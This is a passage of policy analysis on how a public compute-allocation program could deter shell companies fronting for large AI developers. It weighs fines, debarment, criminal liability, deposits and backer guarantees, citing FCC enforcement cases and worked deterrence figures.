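Suppose a front has used its million hours and has $400,000 left. A court may order it to pay $8.2 million, but the program can collect only the $400,000. The controller would have gained about $2 million even if it had known it would be caught, and a larger fine would not change that.

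| Sanction | Effect on an empty shell | Effect on the party behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or treble damages | Takes whatever is left | Strong, if the program can prove its role |
| Debarment (a ban from public programs) | Controller can set up another company | Strong, if the party wants other public contracts |
| Criminal prosecution | Little on the company, but its directors may go to prison | Strong for people who knew of the fraud, but difficult to prove |
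| Deposit | Loses the deposit | Loses the money if it funded the deposit |
| Guarantee | None | Pays once the program proves a breach |

Fines work best against companies with a business to protect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to impose them, according to Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines*. The Court rejected challenges to nearly $200 million in penalties against the three largest wireless carriers. A compute agency would need similar authority to fine the party behind a front, because that party may never have signed an agreement.

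Debarment has the same limitation. The FCC recently banned a major provider from Lifeline, its program of phone subsidies for poor households, according to Law360's *FCC Pulls Major Provider From Lifeline, Citing Violations*. That provider had an ongoing business to lose, unlike a shell company. Banning the large developer behind a shell from a newcomer quota is also pointless, since it doesn't qualify anyway. The ban should therefore cover the shell's directors and whoever controls it, and extend to other public compute and government contracts. Agencies that rely on the developer's products may be reluctant to enforce such a ban because it could hurt them too.

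Criminal liability is useful against nominee directors, since a person can go to prison even if the company is broke. But prosecutors have to prove what each person knew, and the controller may have told the directors very little. A prosecutor can offer leniency to a director who identifies the controller.

People who never signed the application can also be liable under the False Claims Act. In the U.S. Cellular case, the judge held that Allison DiNardo, who allegedly directed Advantage's bidding, could be liable for helping to cause its false claims. The judge kept her in the case even though she had sold her stake before the FCC granted the credits. The program still has to find out who caused the fraud and prove it, possibly years later.

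A guarantee from the startup's main backer would avoid part of this problem. Before the award, the backer would promise to pay if the startup sold its compute hours, hid who controlled it or secretly gave away its model. The program would then have to prove only the breach, not who ordered it. The guarantee should not cover ordinary business failure, because investors would then refuse to sign. Unlike a deposit, a guarantee takes no cash from an honest startup.

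The size of the guarantee depends on how the program releases the hours. If it released all one million at once and caught one front in five, the guarantee would have to be $12.2 million to make cheating unprofitable. Few investors would sign a guarantee that large for a small company. If the program instead released $228,000 worth of hours each month and had a one-in-five chance of catching the front each month, $1.14 million would be enough, because the whole guarantee would be at risk again with every installment.

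A secret controller would not volunteer to sign the guarantee, and might offer a friendly fund with no assets instead. Officials should check that the guarantor can pay and that it supplied most of the startup's money. A startup without a wealthy backer could accept smaller installments and post a smaller deposit. It would train more slowly, but its lack of money would not exclude it from the program.
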